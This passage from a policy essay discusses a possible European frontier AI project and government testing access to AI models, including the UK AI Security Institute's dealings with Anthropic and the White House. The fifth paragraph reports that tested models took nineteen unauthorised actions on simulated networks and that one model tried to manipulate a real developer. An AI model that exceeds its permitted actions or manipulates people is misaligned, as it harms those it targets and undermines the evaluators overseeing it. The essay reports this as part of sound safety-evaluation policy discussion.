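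Leicht expects the United States to try to stop it with tariffs, less intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia chips or limits on the AI coding tools the engineers would use. Members would have to threaten to withhold or divert their own supplies to the chip industry, such as ASML's machines. If they used their strongest threat to protect a new developer, they could hardly also use it to slow the existing ones.

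The project would also add a competitor. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four frontier developers had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 7.8 percent, and a fifth developer with the same risk would raise it to 9.6 percent. A more careful project would add less, but if the other four sped up to stay ahead of it, the total could still exceed 9.6 percent. A project that copied the frontier companies and gave its engineers maximum autonomy would not obviously be more careful.

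Leicht thinks fear of adding another competitor to the race is a bad reason to oppose European frontier models, but accepts that there may be sound economic reasons to oppose them. Forethought advises against the attempt because catching up with the United States would be very hard. The best safety argument for trying is that members could then offer to stop if the United States and China also accepted limits. However, they would first have to spend very heavily to become dangerous enough for the offer to matter.

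### Access for evaluators and security agencies

Governments can also ask for access that serves both aims. A security agency that uses a model to defend hospitals learns what attackers could do with it. An institute that tests a model before release can warn its own government and give the developer a chance to fix the problems it finds. Britain has the most experience with this kind of testing. Its AI Security Institute was among the outside groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

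In late July the institute ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated company networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The tests produced the nineteen unauthorised actions described in the opening section, and in one case Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer. The institute had not told the models to stay off the internet, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports, so the evaluators shared responsibility for the accident. Although the institute depended on a developer's goodwill, it published the results, which were embarrassing for everyone involved. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the evaluators to find out more.

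The UK AI Security Institute's access turned out to be insecure. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although similar American organisations could (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times). Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

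The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by Reuters in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, and nobody has said publicly whether Britain offered or threatened anything. President Trump's new AI task force had announced two days earlier that developers must report security incidents, so the change may owe more to opinion in Washington than to British persuasion.

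Requests of this kind are still easier for Washington to accept than most others, because they don't delay a release by much and American agencies can use the testers' findings. They would fit well in the trusted-partners scheme discussed at the G7. Countries that joined could ask for the right to test a model before their hospitals and power companies rely on it, and to share the results with one another. Public accounts of the scheme mention only using the models, not testing them.
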